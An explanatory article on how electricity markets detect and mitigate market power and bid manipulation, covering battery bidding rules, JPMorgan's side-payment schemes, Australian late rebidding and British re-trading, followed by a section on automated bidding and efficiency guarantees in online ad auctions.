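Neither market-wide change is distinguishable from zero. According to the study's abstract, 30 to 40% of bidders in each market responded, but the detailed results support that only for New England. In New York the share was 13% to 23%, depending on the specification. About four bidders in 75 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, and some of the New York bidders with significant changes had raised their bids. The New York data are also weaker because the researchers didn't know where each plant was and had to use average congestion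 across the state.

The evidence from New England is stronger. The bidders who responded were large, with a median capacity of 244 MW, compared with 99 MW for all the bidders analysed. A large company has more reason to care about mitigation and more staff to predict it. But a $4 cut is small compared with a $100 margin.

However, a seller just past the line is barely pivotal and has little to gain from a very high bid, whether or not anyone is testing it. The threat of mitigation should matter most when a seller is pivotal by hundreds of megawatts, as Company A is in some hours, and a comparison at the line provides little evidence about those hours. Fusar Bassini and colleagues accept that sellers may behave more strategically in extreme conditions. They also had to reconstruct the reference levels, which are confidential.

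### How often mitigation binds

New England's grid operator found that at least one seller was pivotal in 17% of hours in 2019, and it reported no mitigation under the ordinary tests that year. When Fusar Bassini and colleagues simulated the market, a bid also failed the conduct test in 9.7% of hours, but no bid failed the impact test. They then tried tighter rules on the same bids.

| Rule | Hours with replaced bids | Average price cut in those hours | Buyers save over the year |
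|---|---|---|---|
| Current margins | 0 | none | none |
| Conduct margin of 150% or $50 | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| Impact margin of 150% or $50 | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Test all sellers, pivotal or not | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

All the affected hours fell in November and December 2019, when an unusual number of plants were out of service. The strictest version would have lowered the year's average price only from $31.35 to $31.07. The $31.4 million is probably an overestimate, because the simulation holds bids fixed, although sellers would adapt. Some of the bids it replaces may also have reflected real costs, since sellers who aren't pivotal face competition.

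Market monitors, who review these auctions for the operators, mostly approve of the design. ISO New England's External Market Monitor (2020) called conduct and impact tests the best practice, with the aim of intervening as little as possible. Potomac Economics (2024), which monitors New York's energy markets, judged that they performed competitively in the first quarter of 2024, though this doesn't show whether mitigation was the reason. ISO New England conceded, in a passage that Fusar Bassini and colleagues quote, that its thresholds had been in place for years "with little empirical support". Its tighter rule for plants needed for local reliability replaces bids considerably more often.

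Margins can also be too narrow. In ISO New England's day-ahead auction for reserves, a formula sets the impact threshold, which can be as low as $1.50 per MWh, so a trivial change in price could trigger mitigation. After seeing what it called unintended outcomes, ISO New England proposed a floor of $3.

### Why batteries break the method

A gas plant's cost is mostly fuel, whose price an operator can look up. A battery that buys power at $20 per MWh and loses 15% of it in storage has spent about $24 on each MWh it sells, but its competitive bid depends mostly on what it could earn by selling later. If the price is $60 at 3 pm and the owner expects $300 at 7 pm, selling at 3 pm means giving up the expected $300, because the battery will be empty at 7 pm. Its competitive bid at 3 pm is therefore close to $300, and the only evidence for that number is a forecast.

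If the operator cuts the bid to $26, which is the charging cost plus 10%, the battery sells at 3 pm, when the power is worth $60, and has nothing left at 7 pm. When a gas plant's reference level is too low, the owner loses money but the plant still runs. With a battery, the same error may leave customers without power they need in the evening and may raise the evening price.

*Market-Based Battery Operations* (Levitt, Newell and colleagues, 2026), by consultants at the Brattle Group, simulated the effect of capping a battery's bid, using PJM's actual prices for 31 March 2025, a mild day with price spikes. The battery could run for four hours, or 48 five-minute intervals. When it bid the 48th-highest price of the day, it sold only in the best intervals. When its bid was capped at the highest price from the day-ahead auction, it sold much of its energy too early. The consultants were working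 for storage trade groups, and their comparison overstates the uncapped battery's advantage, because nobody knows the 48th-highest price until the day is over. But a cap below that price can still make a battery sell in lower-priced intervals and run out before the best ones.

The same uncertainty protects owners who are withholding. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) points out that regulators have no baseline for a battery's opportunity cost against which to detect manipulation. It proposes an upper bound on storage bids that varies by location and leaves owners free to choose their strategy beneath it. *Minimizing Bid Cost Recovery for Energy Storage with Uniform Pricing* (2026) warns that owners may also inflate bids that operators can't verify, to collect larger side payments.

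### Three ways to mitigate a battery

PJM bases a battery's mitigated bid on the cost of charging it and the energy it loses, and leaves out the value of selling later. According to Levitt and colleagues, it is the only one of the six American operators to do so. PJM also locks real-time bids 65 minutes before each hour. Levitt and colleagues modelled a battery that had bid $190 at 11 am on 23 December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern United States. Twenty minutes later the outlook worsened and the battery's owner would have wanted to raise the bid to $1,000, but the new bid could not take effect until 1 pm. By then the battery had sold 42% of its energy, and the shortage did not begin until 5 pm.

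These rules have done little harm so far because PJM has only about 0.2 GW of batteries that can run for several hours, compared with 16 GW of batteries in California. PJM expects 4 GW by 2030. It already uses projected prices to estimate opportunity costs for fossil-fuel plants whose environmental permits limit their running hours.

California's operator, CAISO, makes the forecast itself. It starts the battery's limit at the day's fourth-highest day-ahead price, or at the wear cost of a charging cycle. A four-hour battery should sell in the four best hours, so the fourth-highest price is the least it would accept. The limit then slopes upwards by an amount based on the gap between the highest and fourth-highest prices. It also varies with how much energy the battery has left, because the last hour's worth should be saved for the best price. The limit can be too low when real-time prices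 run well above day-ahead prices. On a day like 31 March 2025 in PJM, even a limit at the highest day-ahead price would have been too low.

New York and New England let owners supply their own estimates, though New England asks for a supporting analysis. New York applies automatic mitigation to batteries only in New York City and reviews bids elsewhere afterward. Using owners' estimates avoids the operator's forecasting errors, but it brings back the problem that reference levels were meant to solve, because the seller again supplies its own benchmark.

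IESO's *Market Power Mitigation Memo 1.0* (2026) sets out how Ontario's grid operator will treat batteries that bid as a single unit, with one price curve for both charging and discharging. The operator will apply its conduct and impact tests to the discharging part of the curve. It will also reject a bid that claims the battery can hold less than 70% of its registered maximum charge, or that its efficiency is less than half the registered figure, since an owner could withhold power by understating what the battery can do. It won't penalise an owner for holding back energy between 11 pm and 7 am, so that batteries can recharge. But it has yet to decide how to count opportunity cost, or even the cost of charging, in the reference level.

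IESO exempts the charging part of the curve from its energy price tests because a buyer has no incentive to raise the price it pays. That is true of a company that owns only a battery, but it may not be true of one that also owns power plants. If Company A added a 150 MW battery and charged it, demand in the example region would rise from 900 to 1,050 MW and the gas plant would set the price at $90. Company A would pay $13,500 an hour for the charging power, but its coal plants would make $27,500 an hour instead of $8,000, so it would gain overall even if it never sold the stored energy.

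California does mitigate charging bids, but a battery may fail to fill up before the evening if the operator has lowered its buying price. *On the Impact of Alternative Settlement Rules for State-of-Charge-Limited Resources* (2026) cites a CAISO analysis in which this happened less than 1% of the time for most batteries, but more often in the sunny hours just before the evening peak, when a full battery matters most.

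## 2002 to 2026: gaming side payments and late rebids

New York, New England and PJM designed their tests to lower bids that are too high. In 2010 JPMorgan traders began making money in California with the lowest bids the rules allowed, because their profit came from a payment outside the clearing price.

### Why operators pay outside the clearing price

A power station costs money to start and to keep running at its lowest stable output. Suppose CAISO needs an old gas unit for the evening peak and instructs it to run through the quiet hours beforehand. The unit can't run below 91 MW, and running at that level costs its owner $4,100 an hour. At a clearing price of $30 per MWh, it earns only $2,730 an hour. The owner would lose money by following instructions, so CAISO tops up the revenue with a side payment.

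CAISO's side payment, called bid cost recovery, covers what the seller bid, which may be more than it spent. If CAISO accepts a bid of $50 and the price is $30, it pays the remaining $20. The operator also let sellers register a minimum running cost of up to twice CAISO's estimate. When recipients can influence the figure that a payment is measured against, they have a reason to inflate that figure. Household schemes that pay customers for using less than a baseline have the same weakness.

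### Bidding low to be paid high

JPMorgan acquired the rights to several gas plants in Southern California when it bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and often cost more to run than the usual day-ahead price of $30 to $35, yet JPMorgan owed $170 million a year in rent on them. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes how JPMorgan rented two more units in January 2010, partly to learn the market. The two units lost money for eight months.

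In September the traders changed their bids. Each unit could produce between 91 MW and about 225 MW. They registered the highest cost allowed for the first 91 MW, $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per MWh. They bid −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, for everything above that. The auction software therefore calculated the cost of an hour at full output as $8,199 minus $4,020, or about $19 per MWh, and accepted the bids.

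The traders then bid in the real-time auction to buy back everything above 91 MW at about 120% of the day-ahead price. That bid was usually just above the real-time price, so CAISO turned the unit down to its minimum. The payment formula scaled some of its terms by the share of the extra energy that the plant delivered. That share was now zero, so those terms were also zero. The table shows the effect in a simplified hour when both auctions clear at $30.

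| | All terms counted | Formula in use in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered cost of the first 91 MW | $8,199 | $8,199 |
| Negative bids on the other 134 MW | −$4,020 | 0 |
| Day-ahead revenue | −$6,750 | 0 |
| Side payment | none | $8,199 |

JPMorgan also kept $2,730 from its sales after paying for the energy it bought back, so it could collect close to $11,000 in total for power that cost about $4,100 to make.

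Actual payments were somewhat lower. On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and other running costs. A side payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in side payments. A spreadsheet circulating among executives that October gave a "blue sky" estimate of $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit by 2018 if the bids kept working.

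### A new strategy for each fix

CAISO asked FERC for an emergency change to the formula in March 2011. The bidding stopped for about ten days. Then, according to CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011), some of the same plants began bidding again with variations on the earlier bids.

The most profitable strategy exploited the fact that the software scheduled one day at a time. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of the day, so the software scheduled its units at full output. For the hours from midnight to 2 am, JPMorgan bid $999, but the software did not account for those bids when it planned the evening before. By the time it did, the units were at full output and needed a couple of hours to slow down. CAISO paid $999 per MWh for the energy they produced while slowing down, when the market price was about $12. Between April and mid-June,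 JPMorgan received about $49 million from CAISO, more than half of it in side payments, and spent $29 million on fuel and running costs.

Another variation exploited reserves, which are plants that CAISO pays to stand ready to raise output quickly. JPMorgan won reserve contracts with bids of $1, then bid $999 in the real-time auction so that the software cut its units to their minimum output. Large units are slow to raise output from their minimum. In CAISO's example, one could add only 17 MW in ten minutes when CAISO had bought 60 MW of reserves. CAISO's staff had to order such units up by hand and pay JPMorgan its bid price. These orders cost about $3.6 million within five days.

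In June CAISO changed the formula again. It counted negative bids in full whether or not the plant delivered the energy, and it stopped covering losses on a slowdown that began the day before. For manual orders to units with reserve contracts, it now paid the higher of the market price and the unit's reference level. It also closed a loophole that it thought nobody had used. An owner could fix a plant's output at different levels in different hours and collect high prices for the energy produced while the plant moved between those levels. FERC later established that JPMorgan had done almost exactly that in January.

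The bank had tried a cruder trick in the Midwest in October 2010. On a Saturday its traders learned that the region's operator, MISO, had accepted a Michigan plant to run for the last four hours of Sunday. They promptly changed Monday's bid, raising the plant's minimum running time from four hours to 20 and its price for the first 14 hours from $80 to $1,000. MISO's software would have kept the plant on for 16 more hours, and MISO would have paid about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but an employee overrode the software.

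JPMorgan bid at cost from July 2011, then began using four more strategies in March 2012. Some of its units had a registered minimum running time of 24 hours. A bid of −$30 for the three hours before midnight could oblige CAISO to keep such a unit on for the next 21 hours and pay twice its estimated cost. In other cases the traders waited until CAISO announced a manual order, then raised their price from under $50 to $1,000. Late that year FERC let CAISO limit more of the payments for manual orders. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Gives CAISO More Authority to Reduce Payments Associated with Exceptional Dispatch* (2012) notes that the same ten units had received 95% of these orders. FERC also warned CAISO against relying on manual orders, which are meant for emergencies.

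FERC counted 12 strategies, and JPMorgan began ten of them while investigators were already examining its bids. In July 2013 the bank agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

### Why the law turns on intent

All of JPMorgan's energy prices in California were within the permitted range. FERC found that the 20-hour running time in Michigan broke MISO's rules, but it otherwise relied on a general ban on manipulation, which it adopted in 2006 under a law Congress had passed after Enron's schemes. A company breaks the ban if it uses a fraudulent scheme or deceptive practice, with the required state of mind (scienter), in connection with a sale of power that FERC regulates. FERC modelled the ban on the main US rule against securities fraud.

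Enron and others had argued that a regulator should have to write down in advance what it forbids. FERC replied that it could then punish only misconduct it had already seen. Purpose also matters because an honest seller may submit the same bid as a dishonest one. CAISO found that almost all negative bids since 2009, other than JPMorgan's, came from hydroelectric and renewable plants that had to run in certain hours, and their owners delivered the power. JPMorgan's bids made sense only if somebody later reduced the plant's output.

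Investigators had good evidence of that purpose. The bids lost money at market prices, and slides from January 2011 credited a new strategy with capturing the side payments. When CAISO's market monitor asked the traders to explain themselves, they said they wanted CAISO to accept their plants and wanted to respond to real-time prices. They did not mention side payments.

Such evidence may be harder to find when an autobidder places the bids. JPMorgan's traders learned by submitting bids and reading CAISO's daily reports on the results, and a program can learn the same way without anyone recording the reasons for its bids.

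Because JPMorgan settled, no court ruled on FERC's reading of its bids. FERC's ability to enforce the ban has since weakened. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) explains that the US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* strengthened a gas company's claim that FERC could not constitutionally try manipulation cases before its own judges. FERC settled that case, which dated from 2016, in January 2025. It still reaches smaller settlements, such as one listed in its *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025), in which Green Plains agreed to pay $927,900 over gas it had sold at a loss or for almost no profit to benefit its financial positions.

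### Australia's last five minutes

Australian generators exploited the timing of the clearing price. Until October 2021, AEMO set a price every five minutes but paid sellers the average of six of these prices, because metering and data processing in the 1990s could not handle five-minute settlement.

Suppose the price is A$60 for the first 25 minutes of a half-hour. A coal company then moves 60 MW into its top price band, and the last five-minute price jumps to A$9,000. The half-hour average is A$1,550.

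| | Energy (MWh) | At the half-hour average (A$) | At five-minute prices (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal plant running at 300 MW, then 240 MW in the spike | 145 | earns 224,750 | earns 187,500 |
| 60 MW battery selling only in the spike | 5 | earns 7,750 | earns 45,000 |
| Factory using 60 MW, then nothing in the spike | 25 | pays 38,750 | pays 1,500 |

A plant with steady output earns the same under either method, so it gained from price spikes with or without averaging. Averaging paid extra to a company that cut its output to cause a spike, and removed most of the reward for anyone who helped relieve it. A consultant's report for the Australian Energy Council (2017), the generators' industry body, called the factory's problem "retrospective price increases".

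Timing also mattered. Rivals could respond to a price spike early in the half-hour by raising their output and sharing in the high average price, but they had no time to do this after a rebid just before the last interval. AEMC's *Bidding in good faith* points out that retailers also could not start their own plants or ask customers to use less after such a rebid.

### Proving what a trader meant

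The rules required sellers to bid in good faith, meaning they had to genuinely intend to honour a bid unless material conditions changed. In 2009 the AER sued Stanwell, the Queensland generator, over eight rebids made on two days in February 2008.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Stanwell Corporation Limited* (2011) examines each disputed rebid. In one case, the price had fallen to A$54.89 after a run of very high prices. The trader moved 50 MW of the nearly 3,000 MW Stanwell was offering into the top price band. The price did not change, so he rebid again, and within minutes the price reached A$9,494.95. The regulator argued that the second rebid showed he had never meant to honour the first.

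Justice Dowsett disagreed and dismissed the case. The AER had to prove what each trader intended when he made each rebid, and a trader could know that he might rebid again without having decided to. The judge added that a new five-minute price could itself be a change in conditions, since a trader could learn something about how his last move had worked even if the price was unchanged. On that reading, a trader who wanted to rebid would rarely lack a reason. Trying to push the price up was not an offence either, as the AER accepted.

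AEMO was then receiving 6 to 8 million rebids a year, and the AER had spent two years in court over eight.

At the request of South Australia's energy minister, the AEMC replaced the good-faith test with a ban on false or misleading bids, which took effect in 2016. The AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Bidding in Good Faith) Rule 2015 No. 13* (2015) treats every bid as a statement to other companies that the seller won't change it unless it learns that material conditions have changed. Sellers must also make any rebid as soon as practicable and, if it is late, record their reasons at the time. Regulators have since had to adapt this record-keeping duty to automated bidding.

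The new wording still depends on the trader's state of mind. AEMC staff note that a generator may rebid on a belief that is neither likely nor reasonable, provided that it holds the belief. The evidence that the new wording had an effect is modest. The Australian Energy Council (2018), which represents generators, reported the AEMC's finding that late rebidding was not increasing, although rebidding as a whole was. The rule may have helped, but this finding does not show that late rebidding declined.

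Consumers tried competition law instead, in a class action led by Stillwater Pastoral, a farming business. It accused Stanwell and another Queensland generator, CS Energy, of misusing market power through short-notice rebids between 2015 and 2021. The court rejected the claim in December 2024. According to *Watts the power in this market*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, the main reasons were that a large market share did not amount to substantial market power and that any power that came from rebidding was fleeting. Stillwater has to pay more than A$32 million in costs, according to a 2026 Energy News Bulletin headline. At the appeal hearing in March 2026, Stillwater argued that the generators had timed their rebids to maximise price spikes, while Stanwell said the rebids were rational responses to changing forecasts.

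Meanwhile, Sun Metals, a large industrial customer, had asked the AEMC to end the averaging and pay sellers the five-minute price. According to AEMC's *Five Minute Settlement*, Sun Metals argued that averaging encouraged late rebids and kept fast-responding plants out of the market. The AEMC agreed, and the change took effect on 1 October 2021. In the example above, the coal plant would gain less from the spike and the battery would be paid nearly six times as much. There is little direct evidence of the change's effect on late rebids. A simple count would mislead, because many batteries joined the market at the same time and they rebid constantly for ordinary reasons.

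### Selling the same energy again

Britain has a single national wholesale price, even though the power lines from windy Scotland to England are often full. When they are, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) tells plants on the Scottish side to produce less and buys replacement power, mostly from gas plants further south.

For example, the owner of a 50 MW battery behind such a bottleneck sells 25 MWh for the next half-hour at £80 per MWh, and NESO tells the battery not to deliver. The battery is still full and the owner expects to sell the energy again for about £80 per MWh, so the owner will pay NESO £75 per MWh to be released from the sale. NESO pays a gas plant £110 per MWh to serve the buyer. The round costs NESO £875, and the owner keeps £125 and sells the same energy for a later half-hour. If the lines stay full, NESO has to stop the battery again. After six rounds, NESO has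 spent £5,250, the owner has made £750, and the battery has not delivered anything.

The energy regulator Ofgem calls this repetitive re-trading. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) reports NESO's estimate that the practice cost about £64 million in the year to March 2025 and £99 million the year after. Critchley (2026), in *UK*, reports that the trade union Prospect blames profiteering by private investors. But Ofgem finds that storage owners often pay to be stopped, as in the example, and that most of the cost is the replacement power. About 80% of the cost comes from pumped storage, which moves water between reservoirs, though the monthly cost from batteries rose from £0.09 million to £3.9 million in two years.

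NESO's figures are rough. If a storage unit is told to cut output and then raises its planned output within the next 12 hours, NESO counts the increase as a resale, but some increases have other causes. Most of the battery cost comes from units with contracts to help stabilise the grid. These contracts require the units to keep their charge within a set range, which may force them to sell.

Re-trading is legal, but an owner may not declare output that it doesn't expect to produce, or schedule an otherwise loss-making sale in the hope of being curtailed. Ofgem applies this to software as well, and expects owners to prevent their algorithms from shifting sales into periods when NESO is likely to curtail them. Owners with a generation licence must also not benefit excessively from being curtailed. In practice, their bid price has to reflect what they will earn by reselling, and their margin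 should shrink with each round.

### Fines or a new formula

FERC's penalty was heavy, but it came almost three years after the first strategy. If JPMorgan gained the $125 million that FERC identified, a company weighing the same gain against a $410 million payment would still expect to profit if it put its chance of being caught below about 30%. The investigation alone deterred the bank for only eight months before it started again.

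Changing the formula stopped individual tricks much faster, and at little cost to honest sellers. When CAISO applied its midnight rule to 2010, a year when nobody had used the trick, nine units lost about $88,000 in total. MISO already refused to make side payments while a plant was moving between output levels, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day when it tried alternating high and low bids there in February 2011. Market operators can also use a corrected formula to recover money. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) describes how CAISO recalculated past side payments and expected to recover $52 million, regardless of the sellers' intent.

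Each correction to a payment formula covers only the tricks that the operator has understood. CAISO and MISO had to make five filings over JPMorgan's bids, and in four of them they asked for the change to apply from the day of filing so that nobody could exploit the gap in the meantime. A general ban on manipulation is still needed for the months before anyone spots the problem. But where both remedies are available, correcting the formula should come first, because it doesn't require proof of what a trader was thinking.

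Changing the formula can also take years when it affects a whole market. Australia introduced five-minute payments almost six years after Sun Metals requested them. Britain may face a similar wait, because Ofgem concluded that its licence rule can't end re-trading. Even an owner who makes no excessive profit has a reason to resell while the national price is positive. Ofgem decided against a separate policy and is relying on NESO, which is reviewing how it uses storage behind bottlenecks. One longer-term idea is for the operator to fix storage schedules for several hours at a time, within what the power lines can carry, which would reduce re-trading without banning it.

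## 2002 to 2026: advertisers hand their bids to software

As with California's side payments, bidders in advertising auctions found a way to profit from the price formula, and the auctioneers fixed the problem by changing the formula. In 1997 Overture, then called GoTo, introduced search ads that advertisers paid for by the click. It ranked ads by bid alone and charged each advertiser its own bid. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and many soon used software to do it.

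### Robots that chased each other

Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to Birch and $0.60 to Ash, and two slots are for sale. Ash bids $0.60 and Birch takes the top slot with $0.61. Ash has no reason to go higher, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05 and keeps the lower slot. Birch now needs only $0.06 to stay on top. Ash then bids $0.07, and the bids start rising again.

Overture supplied a tool that adjusted bids automatically. The advertiser entered the most it would pay, and the tool raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the best position within that limit. It also cut the bid whenever a lower one would hold the same position. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) found the resulting sawtooth pattern, in which bids climbed slowly and then dropped suddenly, in most of Overture's keyword auctions in 2002 and 2003.

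The drops could cost Overture money. If a single slot were for sale and the price spent equal time at each step between $0.05 and $0.60, Overture would collect about 33 cents a click on average, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with honest bids. To estimate the actual loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky took a year of bids on 1,000 leading keywords and treated each advertiser's highest bid of the week as the value of a click. They calculated what Overture would have earned from a truthful auction, one in which honest bidding is each advertiser's best strategy. On keywords with at least ten bidders, revenue would have been at least 7% higher. Across all keywords, however, the truthful auction would have earned only about two-thirds as much as Overture did, so the evidence that the cycles hurt revenue comes from keywords with many bidders.

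Speed also mattered. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The first has a fast bidding robot, and the others can change their bids only once a day. If the third bids $2.00, the second gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because the robot would outbid it at once. The first advertiser therefore pays $2.02 for a click worth $10.

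Google responded in February 2002 with the generalised second-price rule, under which bidding software saves nothing by lowering its owner's bid by a cent. Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, later adopted the rule too. Yahoo also limited how often software could change a bid, but set no limit for people bidding by hand. Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that such limits would work alone. They thought that allowing only a few changes a day would stop advertisers from responding to real changes in demand, and might help them collude.

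The new rule did not end the jockeying. For 12 days in spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes. On both Google and Yahoo, the median ad held the top slot for 14 minutes. They could not see the bids, so the changes may have had a technical cause. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* used bidding records from two search engines and found signs of bidding cycles. Its model allows such cycles under either price rule.

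Along with the first-price rule, Overture's practice of ranking ads by bid alone contributed to its cycles, because one extra cent over a rival's bid was certain to win the higher slot. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, show that bids can settle under a first-price rule if the quality estimates vary enough from one search to the next, since an extra cent then barely changes the odds of winning it. In their model with two identical advertisers, the first-price auction earns over 60% more than the generalised second-price auction when the lower slot gets 70% as many clicks as the top one.

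### What an autobidder solves

Overture's robots bid to reach a position on the page, while modern autobidders bid to generate sales. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that autobidders now handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic.

The advertiser sets a budget *B* and a target *T*, the highest average cost per sale it will accept. For each search *j*, the software predicts *v*, the expected number of sales from showing the ad, which is the chance of a click times the chance that a click leads to a sale. Winning the search costs *p*, and *x* is 1 if the ad wins and 0 if it loses. The software's problem is:

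maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ

subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B (the budget)

and Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ T × Σ vⱼxⱼ (the target)

Suppose Ash sets a target of $20 per sale, and the day's searches fall into four groups that the software must buy whole.

| Searches | Expected sales | Cost of winning them | Cost per sale | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | $100 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Group 2 | 10 | $180 | $18 | $14.00 |
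| Group 3 | 10 | $280 | $28 | $18.67 |
| Group 4 | 10 | $400 | $40 | $24.00 |

The software buys the first three groups and gets 30 sales for $560. Each sale in the third group costs $28, but the cheap sales in the first group keep the average under $20. With a budget of $300, the software would stop after two groups.

The software doesn't need to see this table, because a single number produces the same choices. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, derived it by putting a price on each limit. Let β be the number of extra sales Ash would gain if its budget rose by a dollar, and α the number it would gain from a dollar of extra room under the target. Winning search *j* brings in *v* sales, uses up *p* dollars of budget and changes the room under the target by *Tv* − *p*. The net gain, in sales, is:

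vⱼ − βpⱼ + α(Tvⱼ − pⱼ) = (1 + αT)vⱼ − (α + β)pⱼ

This is positive whenever the price is below *m* × *v*, where

m = (1 + αT) ÷ (α + β)

In a second-price auction for one slot, Ash's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If Ash bids *m* × *v*, using the same multiplier *m* for every search, it wins every search that is worth its price and no others. With any multiplier between $28 and $40 per expected sale, Ash buys the first three groups in the table. At $30, it would bid 60 cents to show its ad to someone with a 2% chance of buying.

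The formula is optimal only in a truthful auction. Under a first-price rule, a higher bid also raises the price, so the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of the value. The generalised second-price auction for several slots is not truthful either.

Nobody knows the day's prices in advance, so the software adjusts the multiplier during the day. The 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues describes a simple method for a bidder that maximises profit within a budget. A bidder with $300 to spend over 1,000 auctions can spend an average of 30 cents on each. The software lowers its later bids a little after paying 80 cents for an ad, and raises them after losing an auction and spending nothing. When values and prices follow a steady pattern, the total shortfall against perfect foresight grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average shortfall per auction falls to a tenth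 when there are 100 times as many auctions. The guarantee is weaker if prices shift abruptly.

### How the market can lose half its value

Even when each advertiser bids well, the result can be bad for them collectively. Suppose Ash and Birch both use autobidders in a second-price auction, and neither has a budget limit. The table shows the value of two groups of searches to each shop. This value is the shop's target multiplied by its expected sales from those searches, and it is the most the shop would pay for them.

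| Searches | Value to Ash | Value to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Trail shoes | $11 | $100 |
| Road shoes | $90 | $0 |

The best division gives trail shoes to Birch and road shoes to Ash, for a total value of $190. But Ash has no rival for road shoes and gets them free, so its software can spend up to $90 more than trail shoes are worth to Ash and still meet its target. The software can bid 11 times Ash's values, or $121 for trail shoes, while Birch bids $100. Ash then wins both groups and pays $100 for sales worth $101, which meets its target. Birch would have to pay $121 to win searches worth $100 to it. Neither program can improve its result, so this is an equilibrium, and the total value is $101, or 53% of the best. With more extreme numbers, the share falls towards half.

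The market always produces at least half of the best possible total value, as Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved. When the advertiser that should win a search does win it, no value is lost. Otherwise, the winner pays at least the bid of the advertiser that should have won, and that bid is at least the search's value to that advertiser. Total payments are therefore at least as large as the value that the misallocated searches would have produced with the right winners. Each advertiser's target keeps its total payments at or below the value it receives, so all payments together can't exceed the value the market produces. The best possible total is then at most the value from correctly allocated searches plus the payments, which is at most twice what the market produces.

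*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same bound for shopping ads. The bound is for the worst case and does not estimate how much value real ad markets lose.

The example also has a good equilibrium. If Birch bids $1,000 for trail shoes and Ash bids $11, Birch wins them for $11 and Ash can't afford to take them back. But Ash's software still has room under its target. If it uses that room to keep raising its bid, Birch pays more, and once Ash bids more than $100, Birch misses its own target. In research described in the 2024 survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, the starting bids determine which of two equilibria a pair of autobidders reaches. With three autobidders, the bids can cycle forever, much as they did at Overture.

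### Changing the auction

Auction designers have looked for rules that guarantee more than half. Mehta (2022), in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, found one that uses chance. The higher bidder wins outright only if its bid is at least 1.7 times the lower one. Otherwise it wins 60% of the time and the lower bidder wins the other 40%. A bidder that wins outright pays about 12% more than its rival's bid. Ash would have to pay about $112 to win trail shoes outright, but its target allows only $101, so Birch gets them at least 40% of the time.

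The other designs use the auctioneer's knowledge of what each ad is worth. A boost adds a multiple of that value to the advertiser's bid in the ranking. With a boost equal to the value, Ash would have to pay at least $189 to beat Birch for trail shoes. A value-based reserve sets each advertiser's minimum price just below the ad's value to it. If the reserve is 80% of the value, Ash pays $72 for road shoes and no longer has enough surplus to overpay for trail shoes.

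| Auction | Smallest share of the best total it can produce | Total value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 50% | $101 |
| Mehta's random rule, two bidders | 53% | at least $137 |
| Boost equal to the value | 67% | $190 |
| Reserve at 80% of the value | 83% | $190 |

Mehta also proved that the gain from randomization disappears as the number of bidders grows, for any truthful auction that treats all bidders alike and uses only their bids. Larger improvements therefore require the auctioneer to know the bidders' values. The auctioneer may not know them if an outside firm runs the autobidder. A platform that runs the autobidder itself estimates the values with its own models, and it also profits from using those estimates. In the example, reserves raise the platform's revenue from $100 to at least $152, mostly because Ash now pays for searches it used to get free. The platform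 can also use the estimates to raise prices for its own benefit, and litigation over soft reserves has since brought such pricing before the courts.

A first-price auction avoids the loss if every autobidder uses a single multiplier and has only a target to meet. To win both auctions, Ash would then have to bid more than nine times its value on everything and pay those bids, so it would miss its target. But Ash can vary its multiplier. It could bid a cent for road shoes and $100.01 for trail shoes, win both and still meet its target. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that a first-price auction guarantees only half when bidders can vary their multipliers, and about 46% when some of them maximise profit instead of sales. Reserves close to the true values bring both figures towards 100%.

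The figures change again when bidders maximise profit within a budget, as Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) showed in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*. The worst case is 50% of the best total in second-price auctions, 46% in first-price auctions and 39% in generalised second-price auctions, the format used for search ads. For the two second-price formats, they assume that bidders don't overbid, which is what Ash's software does in the example.

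These guarantees weaken further when predictions are uncertain. If each autobidder has information that would change the others' estimates, the winner is often the one whose estimate was too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) find that first-price and second-price auctions can then lose nearly all the value. They restore the guarantee of half the value with an auction that uses several bidders' signals to decide who wins.

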